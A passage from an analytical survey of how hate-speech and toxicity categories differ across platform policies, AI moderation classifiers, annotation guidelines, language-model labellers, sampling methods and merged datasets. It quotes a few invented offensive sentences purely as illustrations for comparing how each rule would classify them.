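| Calling a protected group thieves | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
| Denying that a protected group exists | Tier 1 | No longer listed |
| Comparing women to household objects | Tier 1 | No longer listed |
| "I hate" or "I don't like" a protected group | Tier 2 | No longer listed |
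| Calling people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Tier 2 | Allowed |
| Arguing that women shouldn't teach or serve in the army | Tier 2, as economic exclusion | Allowed |

The first change has a large effect on migrants. Under the earlier rule, "Immigrants are thieves" was a Tier 1 attack, and Tier 1 protected immigrants. Meta now treats accusations of ordinary crime as insults about character, which belong to Tier 2. Tier 2 doesn't protect immigrants, so the sentence now appears to be allowed. Meta didn't remove immigrants from the rule, so a researcher who compared only the lists of protected groups would miss this change.

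Meta also deleted a sentence explaining that a slur creates an atmosphere of exclusion even when the person targeted doesn't belong to the group it refers to. The current text doesn't address the case of a straight teenager who is called a homophobic slur.

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy for advertisers is stricter than its general rule. It bans slurs in any context, including uses that are allowed in posts.

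### Nine platforms since 2022

Like Meta, other platforms have changed their rules. In *How harassment and hate speech policies have changed over time*, Dubois and Reepschlager (2024) compared the policies of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit from 2005 to 2020 and noted that platforms can change them with little notice. Karg's *Would it stay up?* covers nine platforms from 2022 to 2026. Karg counts a new version only if a platform changed what it prohibits or allows, not if it changed only the wording or layout. The nine platforms had 29 versions in total, so they made about 20 substantive changes in roughly four years. Truth Social has no rule on hate, so Karg uses its guidelines as a whole.

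Karg also had a language model apply each version to a set of test statements. The verdicts are the model's readings of the written rules and don't show what moderators do, but the mistakes Karg reports are informative about the wording. Snapchat bans content that "demeans, defames, or promotes discrimination" on grounds that include religion and immigration status. Karg wrote a statement criticising a religion's teaching and another criticising immigration policy, both of which should stay up. The model judged that the 2022 version prohibited the first, and that the 2022, 2024 and March 2026 versions prohibited the second. Snapchat's short rule does little to help a reader separate criticism of an idea from an attack on people, whereas Meta's definition states the distinction.

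Platforms also differ in how they respond to violations. The rules of X, TikTok, LinkedIn and Truth Social allow milder responses than removal, such as showing a post to fewer people or adding a label. A dataset that recorded only whether a post stayed up would group these posts with harmless ones.

### A case that turned on "all" or "some"

In September 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, ruled on a fake video, apparently made with AI, of a Scottish councillor. The video showed her welcoming refugees even if they committed rape (Oversight Board, *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). Meta had left it up on the grounds that the accusation of rape concerned only some refugees.

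The majority of the Board decided that the video accused refugees as a whole of serious sexual crime, which is a Tier 1 attack. A minority thought its target was the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech should have a higher threshold for removal. Both readings are possible because the accusation is in a conditional clause, "even if they", with no "all" or "some".

The outcome depended on the boundary of the hate category because no other rule would have led the majority to remove the video. The majority found that the misinformation policy would have justified only a warning label, and the Board found no breach of the bullying rules because the councillor is a public figure. An annotator using Dynamic's definition wouldn't have had to decide whether the video meant more than half of all refugees, since that definition has no exemption based on that proportion.

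### Hate, harassment and violence in moderation tools

AI moderation tools classify text that people write to chatbots, text that chatbots write, or both. MLCommons, an association of companies and universities, publishes AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give harmful replies. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the benchmark's 12 hazard categories. A reply is hateful if it demeans or dehumanises people on the basis of "sensitive, personal characteristics". The definition doesn't list these characteristics, but it gives profession, political affiliation and criminal history as examples of characteristics that don't count.

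Some attacks on protected groups fall under other categories instead of hate. Encouraging genocide or hate-motivated violence comes under violent crimes, while threats, intimidation and hate-motivated crimes without violence come under nonviolent crimes. There is no general category for harassment or personal insults.

The standard also has exceptions for fiction and education, and annotators are expected to treat truly ambiguous replies as benign. The remark about counting garden tools since the "new arrivals" came might therefore be labelled benign.

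MLCommons still lists its safety benchmark as version 1.0, with 12 categories. The written standard behind it has since been updated, and *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests whether users can trick chatbots into harmful replies, uses version 1.4 of that standard.

*Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) compares the published definitions in 17 safety taxonomies and benchmarks. It treats Llama Guard 3 and 4, two versions of Meta's safety classifier, as identical. Both have 14 categories, and their definition of hate is nearly the same as AILuminate's. Meta therefore defines hate differently for its classifier than for its social networks.

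OpenAI's moderation tool has 13 categories, four of which concern hate and harassment. Hate is based on characteristics such as race, gender and ethnicity, while harassment can have any target. Each has a "threatening" version for content that also involves violence or serious harm. A violent threat against an ethnic group is therefore classified as threatening hate, whereas AILuminate would put it in one of its crime categories.

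The next table applies these rules to five invented sentences, as if a member of the public had posted them or a chatbot had written them. The verdicts are interpretations of the rules' published wording, not decisions by a court, moderator or classifier.

| Sentence | EU Framework Decision | Meta's hateful conduct rule | AILuminate and Llama Guard | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Martin, you're a selfish fool." | Not covered | Not covered | No clear category | Harassment |
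| "Muslims are idiots." | Probably not incitement | Tier 2 | Hate | Hate |
| "Immigrants are idiots." | Group too general | Allowed: Tier 1 protection only | Hate, if immigration status is "sensitive" | Hate or harassment |
| "Pensioners are useless." | Age not covered | Allowed: age alone doesn't count | Hate, if age is "sensitive" | Hate or harassment |
| "Bring sticks and we'll run the Muslims out of town." | Incites violence | Mainly a matter for Meta's separate violence policy | Violent crimes | Hate, threatening |

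The last row shows a problem with collecting examples by category name. The EU rule covers the call for violence but probably none of the insults. AILuminate puts the insults in its hate category and the call for violence in a different one. A researcher who combined "illegal hate speech" from one source with "hate" from the other might find that the two sets have almost no conduct in common.

The boundaries between categories can differ even within a single system. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a safety classifier whose training data divides hate into 15 fine categories, grouped under broader ones that include hate speech, harassment, insults and toxicity. For evaluation, its makers replaced these with four categories under two headings, attacks on groups and attacks on individuals. The evaluation can show whether the classifier identifies the right kind of target, but not whether it learned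 the finer distinctions in its training data.

### Perspective and toxicity

Many researchers have used Perspective, a free tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, instead of writing a definition. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the tool's last day of service. Jigsaw isn't offering to help users move to another tool.

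Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, found 241 papers that used or studied Jigsaw's Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to measure online discussion in 50. Besides toxicity, the API scores text for severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats. Jigsaw defined each category in a sentence and didn't explain how they relate, so researchers studying hate had to decide whether "toxicity" or "identity attack" was the better substitute for it.

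Under Jigsaw's public definition, a toxic comment must be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and also likely to make people leave the discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for annotators required only one of these conditions. An annotator could therefore label a rude joke toxic even if it kept everyone in the conversation, which the public definition would not allow. The classifier learned from labels that followed the looser rule.

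The second condition is doubtful in any case. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent on social media, which suggests that toxicity keeps some readers engaged. They also cite a study of tweets from members of the US Congress, in which no cut-off on Perspective's score gave an F1 above 0.33 for political incivility. Perspective may have measured toxicity better than this, but the study shows the risk of using a toxicity score to measure a related category.

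Jigsaw also retrained the classifier without giving each version a number that researchers could cite. In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models produce toxic continuations. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Neither the texts nor the published definition had changed. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark.

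After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to repeat such a check. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, but these don't cover new texts.

### What a dataset inherits from a borrowed rule

When researchers adopt a rule written for legal or moderation decisions, they also adopt its threshold, its exceptions and its reliance on neighbouring rules to cover other content. Labels based on the Framework Decision mark most insults as negative because they aren't crimes. Labels based on Meta's rule may mark cursing at women as harmless if it follows a break-up. AILuminate assigns each prompt to a hazard category, but its annotators only decide whether the reply is unacceptable under any category. A reply to a "hate" prompt could fail because it encourages violence, so researchers can't assume that every failed reply in this group is hateful.

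Converting older labels to a standard can also lose information or change what the labels mean. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, maps labels from other datasets onto the MLCommons categories. Race, religion, gender and age all become "hate", so the new label no longer shows which kind of group was targeted. "Insult" also becomes "hate", although an insult needn't concern anyone's group. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) combines AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories so that each has enough training examples. One category covers both hate and defamation, so the classifier gives the same label to a false accusation against one person and an attack on an ethnic group. The paper also leaves out elections because that part of the standard was still unstable.

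Existing labels don't change when a platform rewrites its rule. Suppose a researcher collects Facebook posts from 2024 and 2025 and uses Meta's decisions as labels. If moderators followed the written rule, "Immigrants are thieves" would be labelled hateful in 2024 and acceptable in 2025, and a classifier trained on both years would be trained on contradictory labels. Recording the date of the rule behind each label would explain the conflict, but the researcher would still have to choose one version of the rule or have the posts labelled again.

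Labels can also be wrong under the rule in force at the time. Two people reported the video of the Scottish councillor, but it stayed up without human review until the Oversight Board took the case. A dataset collected before the ruling would have recorded the video as acceptable, and one collected afterwards would have recorded it as hateful, although the rule's relevant wording had not changed.

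Zufall and colleagues' approach makes it easier to handle changes to which groups a law protects. Their annotators recorded attacks on women, refugees and left-wing parties, although the Framework Decision doesn't protect these groups. If a country added women to its law, researchers could work out new verdicts from the existing answers without rereading the posts. Changes to the prohibited conduct are harder to handle. When Meta moved accusations of theft to Tier 2, it left accusations of murder in Tier 1. Annotators who had recorded both as "accusation of crime" would have to read the posts again.

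## How annotators and sampling change what a category contains

Two teams can use the same definition and still end up with different posts in their "hate" category. Their annotators may have different instructions or politics. The teams may also combine the annotators' answers by different rules, or collect posts from different places.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of instructing annotators. Prescriptive guidelines set out one view of hate, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. A platform enforcing its own rules needs labels of this kind. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, which suits researchers studying how opinions vary.

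If two annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, either one of them has made a mistake or the guidelines have a gap. Under descriptive guidelines, both may have answered correctly, so a low kappa is not a sign of a bad dataset. But a careless answer then looks exactly like a sincere minority opinion.

Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate but object to datasets that choose neither. They rated 11 English datasets and judged Dynamic and CAD very prescriptive and OLID moderately so. The datasets of Davidson and of Waseem and Hovy fitted neither approach. Waseem and Hovy, for instance, had 11 criteria, but one requires annotators to decide for themselves whether a hashtag is "problematic".

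To show how much the instructions matter, the team recruited 60 people in the UK and randomly split them into three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset as hateful or not.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? Detailed guidelines supplied | 93.7% | 0.78 |
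| Control | The same question, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among more than two annotators, corrected for chance. The kappa of 0.20 implies that the 73.9% agreement was only slightly higher than the roughly 67% that chance alone would have produced.

Davidson's three annotators had split two to one on each of these tweets, yet people with detailed guidelines agreed on them almost 94% of the time. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from the instructions. High agreement doesn't show that the guidelines were good, however, because people could agree just as well on a rule that ignored every insult to women.

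The control group's definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members, which is about as much detail as many papers report. Members of the control group agreed with each other no more than the people who gave their personal opinion did, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which tweets their members disagreed about.

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, had already found that a short definition does little to improve agreement among annotators. They collected German tweets about the European refugee crisis and asked 56 people to judge 20 of them, showing 25 people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet and the other 31 no definition.

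| Share of "yes" answers | With the definition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Is this hate speech? | 32.6% | 40.3% |
| Should Twitter ban it? | 32.6% | 17.6% |

Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.18 and 0.29 across the groups and questions, and the definition didn't consistently raise it. The researchers themselves had reached only 0.38 when they labelled a larger set of the tweets.

The definition changed people's answers about banning. People who weren't shown it would have banned fewer than half of the tweets they considered hateful, while those who saw it gave the same answer 96% of the time when asked whether a tweet was hateful and whether it should be banned. Ross and colleagues concluded that people had partly brought their own opinions into line with the definition. But the definition was a rule about what Twitter doesn't allow, so some participants may instead have taken the question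 about banning to mean whether a tweet broke that rule.

### Annotators' beliefs

When guidelines leave room for judgement, the contents of a category depend on who the annotators are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts contained swear words but no prejudice, five were in African American English (a set of varieties of English common among Black Americans), and five expressed prejudice against Black people without swearing, such as "Where is white history month?"

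Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes. One set of questions measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. The table shows how these political views and attitudes correlated with the ratings.

| Posts | Rating | Correlation with racist beliefs | Correlation with conservative politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Racist | −0.57 | −0.44 |
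| African American English | Racist | 0.09 | 0.08 (not quite significant) |
| Swearing | Offensive | Not significant | 0.17 |

People with more racist beliefs saw less racism in the anti-Black posts and slightly more in the African American English ones. Racist beliefs and ratings of racism shared about a third of their variation (the squared correlation) for the anti-Black posts, but less than 1% for the posts in African American English.

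A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, gives stronger evidence for the finding on African American English. Six people from different racial and political groups rated each post. Conservatives again rated the posts in African American English as more racist, and this time also as more offensive. Some of these posts contained swearing or reclaimed slurs, so conservative annotators may have been reacting partly to those.

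Sap and colleagues did not find that white annotators rated African American English as more toxic than Black annotators did, though they had expected to. Black participants rated the anti-Black posts only slightly more offensive than white participants did, at 3.85 against 3.59 out of 5. Cercas Curry and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience, but these results suggest that race alone may be a poor guide to who has it. A team that recruited equal numbers of Black and white annotators but ignored their politics could still get skewed labels.

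*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) reports a similar bias in classifiers. Those trained on each of five Twitter datasets flagged tweets in African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than tweets in Standard American English. Annotators' reactions are one possible cause. The search terms may be another, since Davidson's list included words that some African Americans use in everyday conversation.

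Users of a dataset can rarely check for such effects. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that 78 report nothing about the annotators' demographics. The rest most often report age and gender (33 datasets each), and only three report political leanings.

### Language models as annotators

Dataset makers now often use language models to label posts, and a model can draw the boundary of a category in a different place from people. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, compared the two on hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. In a first trial, people answered a single question about each comment and hardly agreed, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then split the task into two questions:

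1. Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy?
2. Does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through hostility or stereotypes?

A comment counts as anti-immigrant if the answer to both questions is yes. With this version, Krippendorff's alpha rose to between 0.43 and 0.49. Most of the remaining disagreement was about the second question.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, then labelled 25,974 comments about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled them twice, once with each version of the task. Qwen3.5 answered the two questions with and without step-by-step reasoning.

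| Model | Version of the task | Comments labelled anti-immigrant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Two questions | 5,651 | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | One question | 7,847 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5 | Two questions, with reasoning | 7,961 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | Two questions, without reasoning | 8,315 | 32.0% |

Given the same questions and comments, Qwen3.5 put 41% more comments in the category than GPT-5.2 did. Changing the form of the question made almost as much difference as changing the model.

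Human annotators labelled 21.7% of a 1,200-comment test set as anti-immigrant, which is close to the lowest figure. That share is probably higher than they would have found in the full collection, because the researchers deliberately filled the test set with comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged. Annotators confirmed only 61% of GPT-5.2's positive labels from the two-question version and 49% of those from the single question.

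The extra comments were concentrated in certain topics. GPT-5.2 flagged 62% of the comments about welfare and economic competition with one question, but 34% with two, almost the same share as people did. On border control, both models flagged 45 to 63 percentage points more comments than people did with either version. They seem to have treated negative remarks about borders as hostility to immigrants, although this had little effect on the overall scores.

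Model labels can still be useful for training. When Hakimi and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,800 labels from either people or GPT-5.2, the results on the human-labelled test set were similar. Labelling all 25,974 comments with GPT-5.2 cost $28. Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on 24,774 of those labels, excluding comments reserved for evaluation, than when trained on the human labels. The human labels are themselves a limited standard because they came from six annotators, most of them white and all living in Germany, whom the researchers hadn't screened for political orientation.

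Other models also tend to label more texts as hate than people do. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compares labels from GPT-5-mini with human ones and finds 86.4% agreement. The model labelled 748 texts as hate that people had considered non-hateful, while the opposite happened 270 times.

Models can also change which groups appear in the category. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on the MHS scale and found that all nine reported hatefulness more readily in comments targeting Muslims than their general strictness would predict. Most did so less readily in comments targeting gay people. If these models labelled a dataset, it would probably contain relatively more attacks on Muslims and fewer on gay people than if the original annotators had labelled it. Question order also affected the models' answers, as Kern and colleagues found it did with people. Asking about genocide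 first and sentiment last made four of the nine models significantly less likely to choose the more hateful answers.

More detailed instructions may not solve this for language models as well as they did for people. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) first gave nine models only the name of the category, such as "toxic". Adding definitions, examples or automatically refined prompts corrected only 34.8% of the models' errors, which were counted as disagreements with the dataset's gold labels. The models included GPT-4o-mini and several from the Llama family, so newer ones may be easier to correct.

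### How several answers become one label

Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 use a simple majority vote for the gold label. Another 27 use additional annotators, eight use meetings to settle disagreements, and nine exclude disputed posts. A few use a threshold other than half, so a minority of votes can be enough to label a post as hate.

The table applies four rules to invented posts, each with yes-or-no votes from five annotators. The expert follows guidelines like Dynamic's, which exclude men as a target but include coded remarks.

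| Post | Votes for hate | Majority | Two votes are enough | Discard split votes | Expert settles split votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are idiots." | 5 | Hate | Hate | Hate | Hate |
| "Men are hopeless with children." | 3 | Hate | Hate | Discarded | Not hate |
| "I count my garden tools now the 'new arrivals' are here." | 2 | Not hate | Hate | Discarded | Hate |
| "What a bloody awful Monday." | 0 | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate | Not hate |

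The majority and the expert each label two posts as hateful, but not the same two, so a researcher who compared only the number of hateful posts would miss the difference.

A majority of a few people is also partly a matter of luck. Suppose 40% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, and a team picks three at random. The probability that at least two of them call it hateful is

0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352

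If two teams each pick three annotators, their gold labels will differ with probability 2 × 0.352 × 0.648, or about 46%, even if both teams use the same guidelines and the same kind of annotator.

Larger groups of annotators give steadier results. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, individuals disagreed widely, but the share who considered each tweet hateful was similar in both groups, even though only one group had seen the definition. The two groups' shares had a correlation of 0.895 across the 20 tweets. Few teams can afford 25 or more annotators for every post.

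Some evidence suggests that the majority label reflects more than chance. An expert relabelled 120 of the TikTok comments without seeing the earlier answers and agreed with the majority on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. The expert also agreed with individual annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another.

Discarding disputed posts can greatly shrink a category. Keeping only posts with unanimous labels would have removed about three quarters of the hate speech in Davidson's dataset, including the 100 majority-hateful tweets that Röttger and colleagues used in their experiment. A classifier tested on the remaining posts would probably score better, because the difficult cases would be gone.

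For descriptive datasets, Röttger and colleagues object to giving each item a single label, because that hides the range of opinion the dataset is meant to record. Dataset makers can instead publish every annotator's answer, or combine the answers in a statistical model, as MHS does by adjusting for how severely each annotator rates.

### Keywords, pages and accounts

Annotators can only label the posts they receive. Wang and colleagues found three main ways of choosing posts, and 47 datasets combine more than one method:

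- 73 datasets search for keywords or hashtags.
- 26 collect posts from chosen pages or forums, or messages sent to chosen accounts.
- 25 collect the posts that chosen users write.

If three teams label misogyny using identical guidelines but collect posts differently, a classifier could learn something quite different from each dataset. A team that searches for sexist slurs will find open insults, along with friendly uses of the same words. If another team collects replies to female politicians, much of the misogyny it finds will also concern politics. A third team that follows accounts known for misogyny will collect whatever those few people like to write about.

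Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, looked for such effects in six datasets. These were tweets collected by Founta and by Waseem and Hovy, Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition, and collections by Razavi, by Kumar, and by Warner and Hirschberg. They merged each dataset's labels into "abuse" and "no abuse" and trained the same type of classifier on each dataset. They also counted how much of the abuse contained a word from a list of abusive words, as a rough measure of explicitness.

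| Dataset | How its makers chose posts | Abuse containing a listed word | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | Random sample with extra abuse | 77% | 0.88 |
| Founta | Random sample with extra abuse | 76% | 0.87 |
| Razavi | Random sample with extra abuse | 65% | 0.83 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | By topic | 51% | 0.72 |
| Waseem and Hovy | By topic | 44% | 0.80 |
| Kumar | By topic | 33% | 0.70 |

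Classifier scores generally fall as abuse becomes less explicit, as expected, since implicit abuse is harder to recognise. The exception is Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where more than half of the abuse contains no listed word but the classifier did almost as well as on Razavi's.

### Football and one prolific account

To explain the exception, Wiegand and colleagues looked for the words most closely associated with abuse in Waseem and Hovy's tweets. They used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often posts containing a word are abusive with how often posts are abusive in general:

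PMI = log [P(abusive | word) / P(abusive)]

A word with no connection to abuse has a PMI of 0. About 35% of the tweets were abusive, so if 90% of the tweets containing a particular word were abusive, the ratio would be 0.90 / 0.35, or about 2.6, and the word's PMI would be positive.

In Founta's dataset, the top ten words were almost all swear words and slurs. In Waseem and Hovy's, the top four were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer". Many of the tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, and these were often sexist. The dataset had few harmless tweets about sport to balance them.

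The researchers then took a classifier trained on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier had in effect learned to treat football as a sign of abuse, and it flagged 70% of the tweets as abusive when no more than about 5% were.

They also removed 25 topic words they considered unrelated to abuse, and the macro-F1 on the original dataset fell from 0.80 to 0.75. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 0.76. These drops are weaker evidence than the football test, because removing any set of informative words is likely to lower a score. But the 25 words made up only about 0.2% of the vocabulary, and the researchers expect that other biased words remained.

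Other datasets sampled by topic had similar problems. In Warner and Hirschberg's dataset, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the words most predictive of abuse, because of the antisemitic claim that Jews control the American media. In Kumar's, even common Arabic names were strongly associated with abuse.

Waseem and Hovy's dataset was also biased because a few users had written most of its racist and sexist tweets. Only nine users had sent the racist tweets, and Wiegand and colleagues found that a single account had written 1,915 of them, or 99% of those in their copy. Two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets. Two other teams had reported good results from adding information about users to their classifiers, but both had tested the idea only on this dataset.

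The six datasets also came from different websites, so sampling may not explain all the differences between them. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two factors by drawing both random and topic-based samples from each of two sources, the Wikipedia comments and comments from the Civil Comments platform. The table shows the classifiers' F1 on the abusive class.

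| Source | Random sample | Sample chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Civil Comments | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Choosing by topic lowered the score for both sources, but by less than the gap between them. Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. But the two sources also had different labelling procedures, so some of that gap may come from annotation. The choice of topic also mattered, since comments from the second source that mentioned "Trump" gave an F1 of 0.39, higher than either sample in the table.

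Sampling also affects how well a classifier works on other datasets, though *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) found no consistent answer about which properties of a dataset help most.

Wiegand and colleagues suggest that dataset makers add random posts containing the biased words, so that "football" also appears in plenty of harmless tweets, and limit the number of posts from each author. The limit has to be applied while the team is still collecting posts, because limiting Waseem and Hovy's existing dataset to 50 tweets per author would leave fewer than 100 tweets in its racism category.

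## What happens when datasets are merged and classifiers cross between them

A team with a small or unbalanced dataset can try to improve it by adding posts from other datasets. The combined dataset will cover more authors, topics and targets than any of the originals. But the team first has to decide which labels mean the same thing, and the labels' names are a poor guide to that.

### Six datasets compared by their words

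Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, checked whether classes with similar names contain similar posts. They used six English datasets: Davidson's, Waseem and Hovy's, HatEval, the Wikipedia comments from a Jigsaw competition, tweets from a 2018 competition on detecting misogyny, and TRAC, a set of Facebook comments labelled for overt and covert aggression. They first read the definitions and gave classes that seemed equivalent the same standard label:

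| Standard label | Classes that received it |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | Davidson's hate speech; HatEval's hate speech; Wikipedia's "identity hate"; Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism combined |
| Misogyny-sexism | Waseem and Hovy's sexism; the 2018 competition's misogyny |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia's "toxic"; Davidson's hate speech and offensive language combined |
| Aggression | TRAC's overt and covert aggression combined |

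They kept aggression separate from toxicity because TRAC also covers subtler hostility, such as insincere politeness. The Wikipedia labels were internally inconsistent. Insults and threats should be kinds of toxic comment, but 301 comments labeled "insult" and 22 labeled "threat" aren't labeled "toxic".

Fortuna and colleagues then compared the classes using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that appear in similar contexts. They averaged the word vectors in each post, averaged the post vectors in each class, and measured the distances between the class averages.

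Some classes with the same standard label were far apart. Davidson's hate speech was close to HatEval's hate speech and Wikipedia's "identity hate", but farther from Waseem and Hovy's racism and sexism. Waseem and Hovy's sexism was closer to Wikipedia's "toxic" comments than to the misogyny from the 2018 competition. Wikipedia's "toxic" class was far from TRAC's aggression, although both are umbrella terms. It was even far from the "severe toxic" comments in the same dataset.

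An average of word vectors mostly captures vocabulary and topic. "Immigrants are idiots, not doctors" and "Immigrants are doctors, not idiots" have the same average because they contain the same words. If two teams shared a definition of sexism but one collected tweets about football and the other collected replies to politicians, their classes would probably be far apart. So the distances show that the classes contain different material, but not that the definitions caused the difference.

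The racism class in Waseem and Hovy's dataset was the most uniform of all, which Fortuna and colleagues took as a sign of a well-defined category. But one account wrote nearly all of the tweets in that class, so the uniformity may just reflect one person's habits.

In a second experiment, Fortuna and colleagues ran Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity tool, on each class together with the harmless posts from the same dataset. Its F1 for toxicity was higher on Davidson's tweets than on the Wikipedia comments. This is weak evidence that the two classes differ, because 83% of Davidson's tweets are hateful or offensive, while only about 10% of the Wikipedia comments are harmful. A program that flagged everything would score 0.91 on the tweets and about 0.18 on the comments.

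Perspective did worse on TRAC than on Wikipedia, and this result is harder to dismiss because flagging everything in TRAC would score 0.73. Perspective was trained partly on Wikipedia comments, which gave it an advantage there, but the gap still suggests that merging "aggression" with "toxicity" would be a mistake.

Fortuna and colleagues concluded that most public datasets are incompatible. They advised dataset makers not to invent new names for existing concepts, and to show how any new category relates to the old ones.

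### Three label schemes reduced to yes or no

Many researchers convert every label to "yes" or "no" to avoid matching fine-grained categories, but they still have to choose what "yes" means. The table applies two possible rules to three datasets. The counts for Davidson's and Founta's datasets are rounded figures calculated from the label shares that Khurana and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Original label | Tweets | Is it hate? | Is it abuse? |
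|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Hate speech | 1,430 | Yes | Yes |
| Davidson | Offensive | 19,200 | No | Yes |
| Davidson | Neither | 4,170 | No | No |
| Founta | Hateful | 4,970 | Yes | Yes |
| Founta | Abusive | 27,150 | No | Yes |
| Founta | Spam | 14,030 | No | No |
| Founta | Normal | 53,850 | No | No |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 3,383 | Yes | Yes |
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 1,972 | Yes | Yes |
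| Waseem and Hovy | Neither | 11,559 | No | No |

Röttger and colleagues applied the first rule to Davidson's and Founta's tweets so that the labels would match HateCheck's. Wiegand and colleagues applied the second, reducing the labels in their six datasets to "abuse" and "no abuse".

Under the first rule, 11,755 of the 141,714 tweets (8%) are positive. The second rule raises this to 58,105 (41%) by also counting the 46,350 offensive and abusive tweets, about a third of the collection, as positive.

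Both rules discard information. Under the hate rule, 36% of the negative tweets are offensive or abusive, but the new label doesn't distinguish them from harmless ones. The rule also removes the distinction between sexism and racism, which together make up 46% of the positive tweets. The abuse rule puts about 6,400 hateful tweets from Davidson and Founta in the same class as the 46,350 offensive and abusive ones. A researcher who receives only the merged file can't recover the original labels.

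Merging can also train a classifier on contradictory labels for the same kind of post. "Gay people are idiots" would probably be hateful in Davidson's and Founta's datasets, but Waseem and Hovy's annotators had no label for it except "neither", which becomes "no". "Women are hopeless drivers" counts as sexism in Waseem and Hovy's dataset, which becomes "yes", but Davidson's annotators often labeled sexist remarks as merely offensive, which becomes "no" under the hate rule.

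Röttger and colleagues defend counting offensive tweets as non-hateful by noting that Davidson and colleagues explicitly describe them that way. This is a good reason when a researcher uses one dataset at a time, but pooling datasets combines negative labels that mean different things. In Davidson and colleagues' dataset, a negative label means that annotators saw no hate of any kind, while in Waseem and Hovy's it means only that they saw neither racism nor sexism.

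### Large merged collections

MetaHate is one of the largest merged collections. According to *Advancing Hate Speech Detection with Transformers* (Chapagain et al., 2025), its creators reviewed more than 60 datasets and combined 36 of them. They labelled every comment as hate or non-hate because most existing datasets already fitted that format. Of the 1,226,202 unique comments, 253,145 (20.6%) are labelled as hate. The creators excluded synthetic texts, including datasets such as Dynamic and HateCheck.

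About a quarter of the 1,667,496 entries in the 36 datasets were repeats. Two teams may have labelled the same tweet differently, in which case whoever merges their datasets has to choose one label or discard the tweet.

In *From Languages to Geographies* (2024), Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found 143 candidate datasets in eight languages and kept the 75 that had documentation, were available, and dealt with hate speech as the United Nations broadly defines it. The most common reason for rejecting a dataset was that it covered toxicity or offensiveness instead. They published the results as "supersets", one for each language. The English superset has about 360,000 rows, according to Tonneau's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

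This rule excludes some of the broadest categories, but it applies to whole datasets. The 29 English datasets that passed still have very different labels, including racism and sexism, hostile and benevolent sexism, and the eight levels of MHS. Anyone who wants a single hate label has to convert each scheme.

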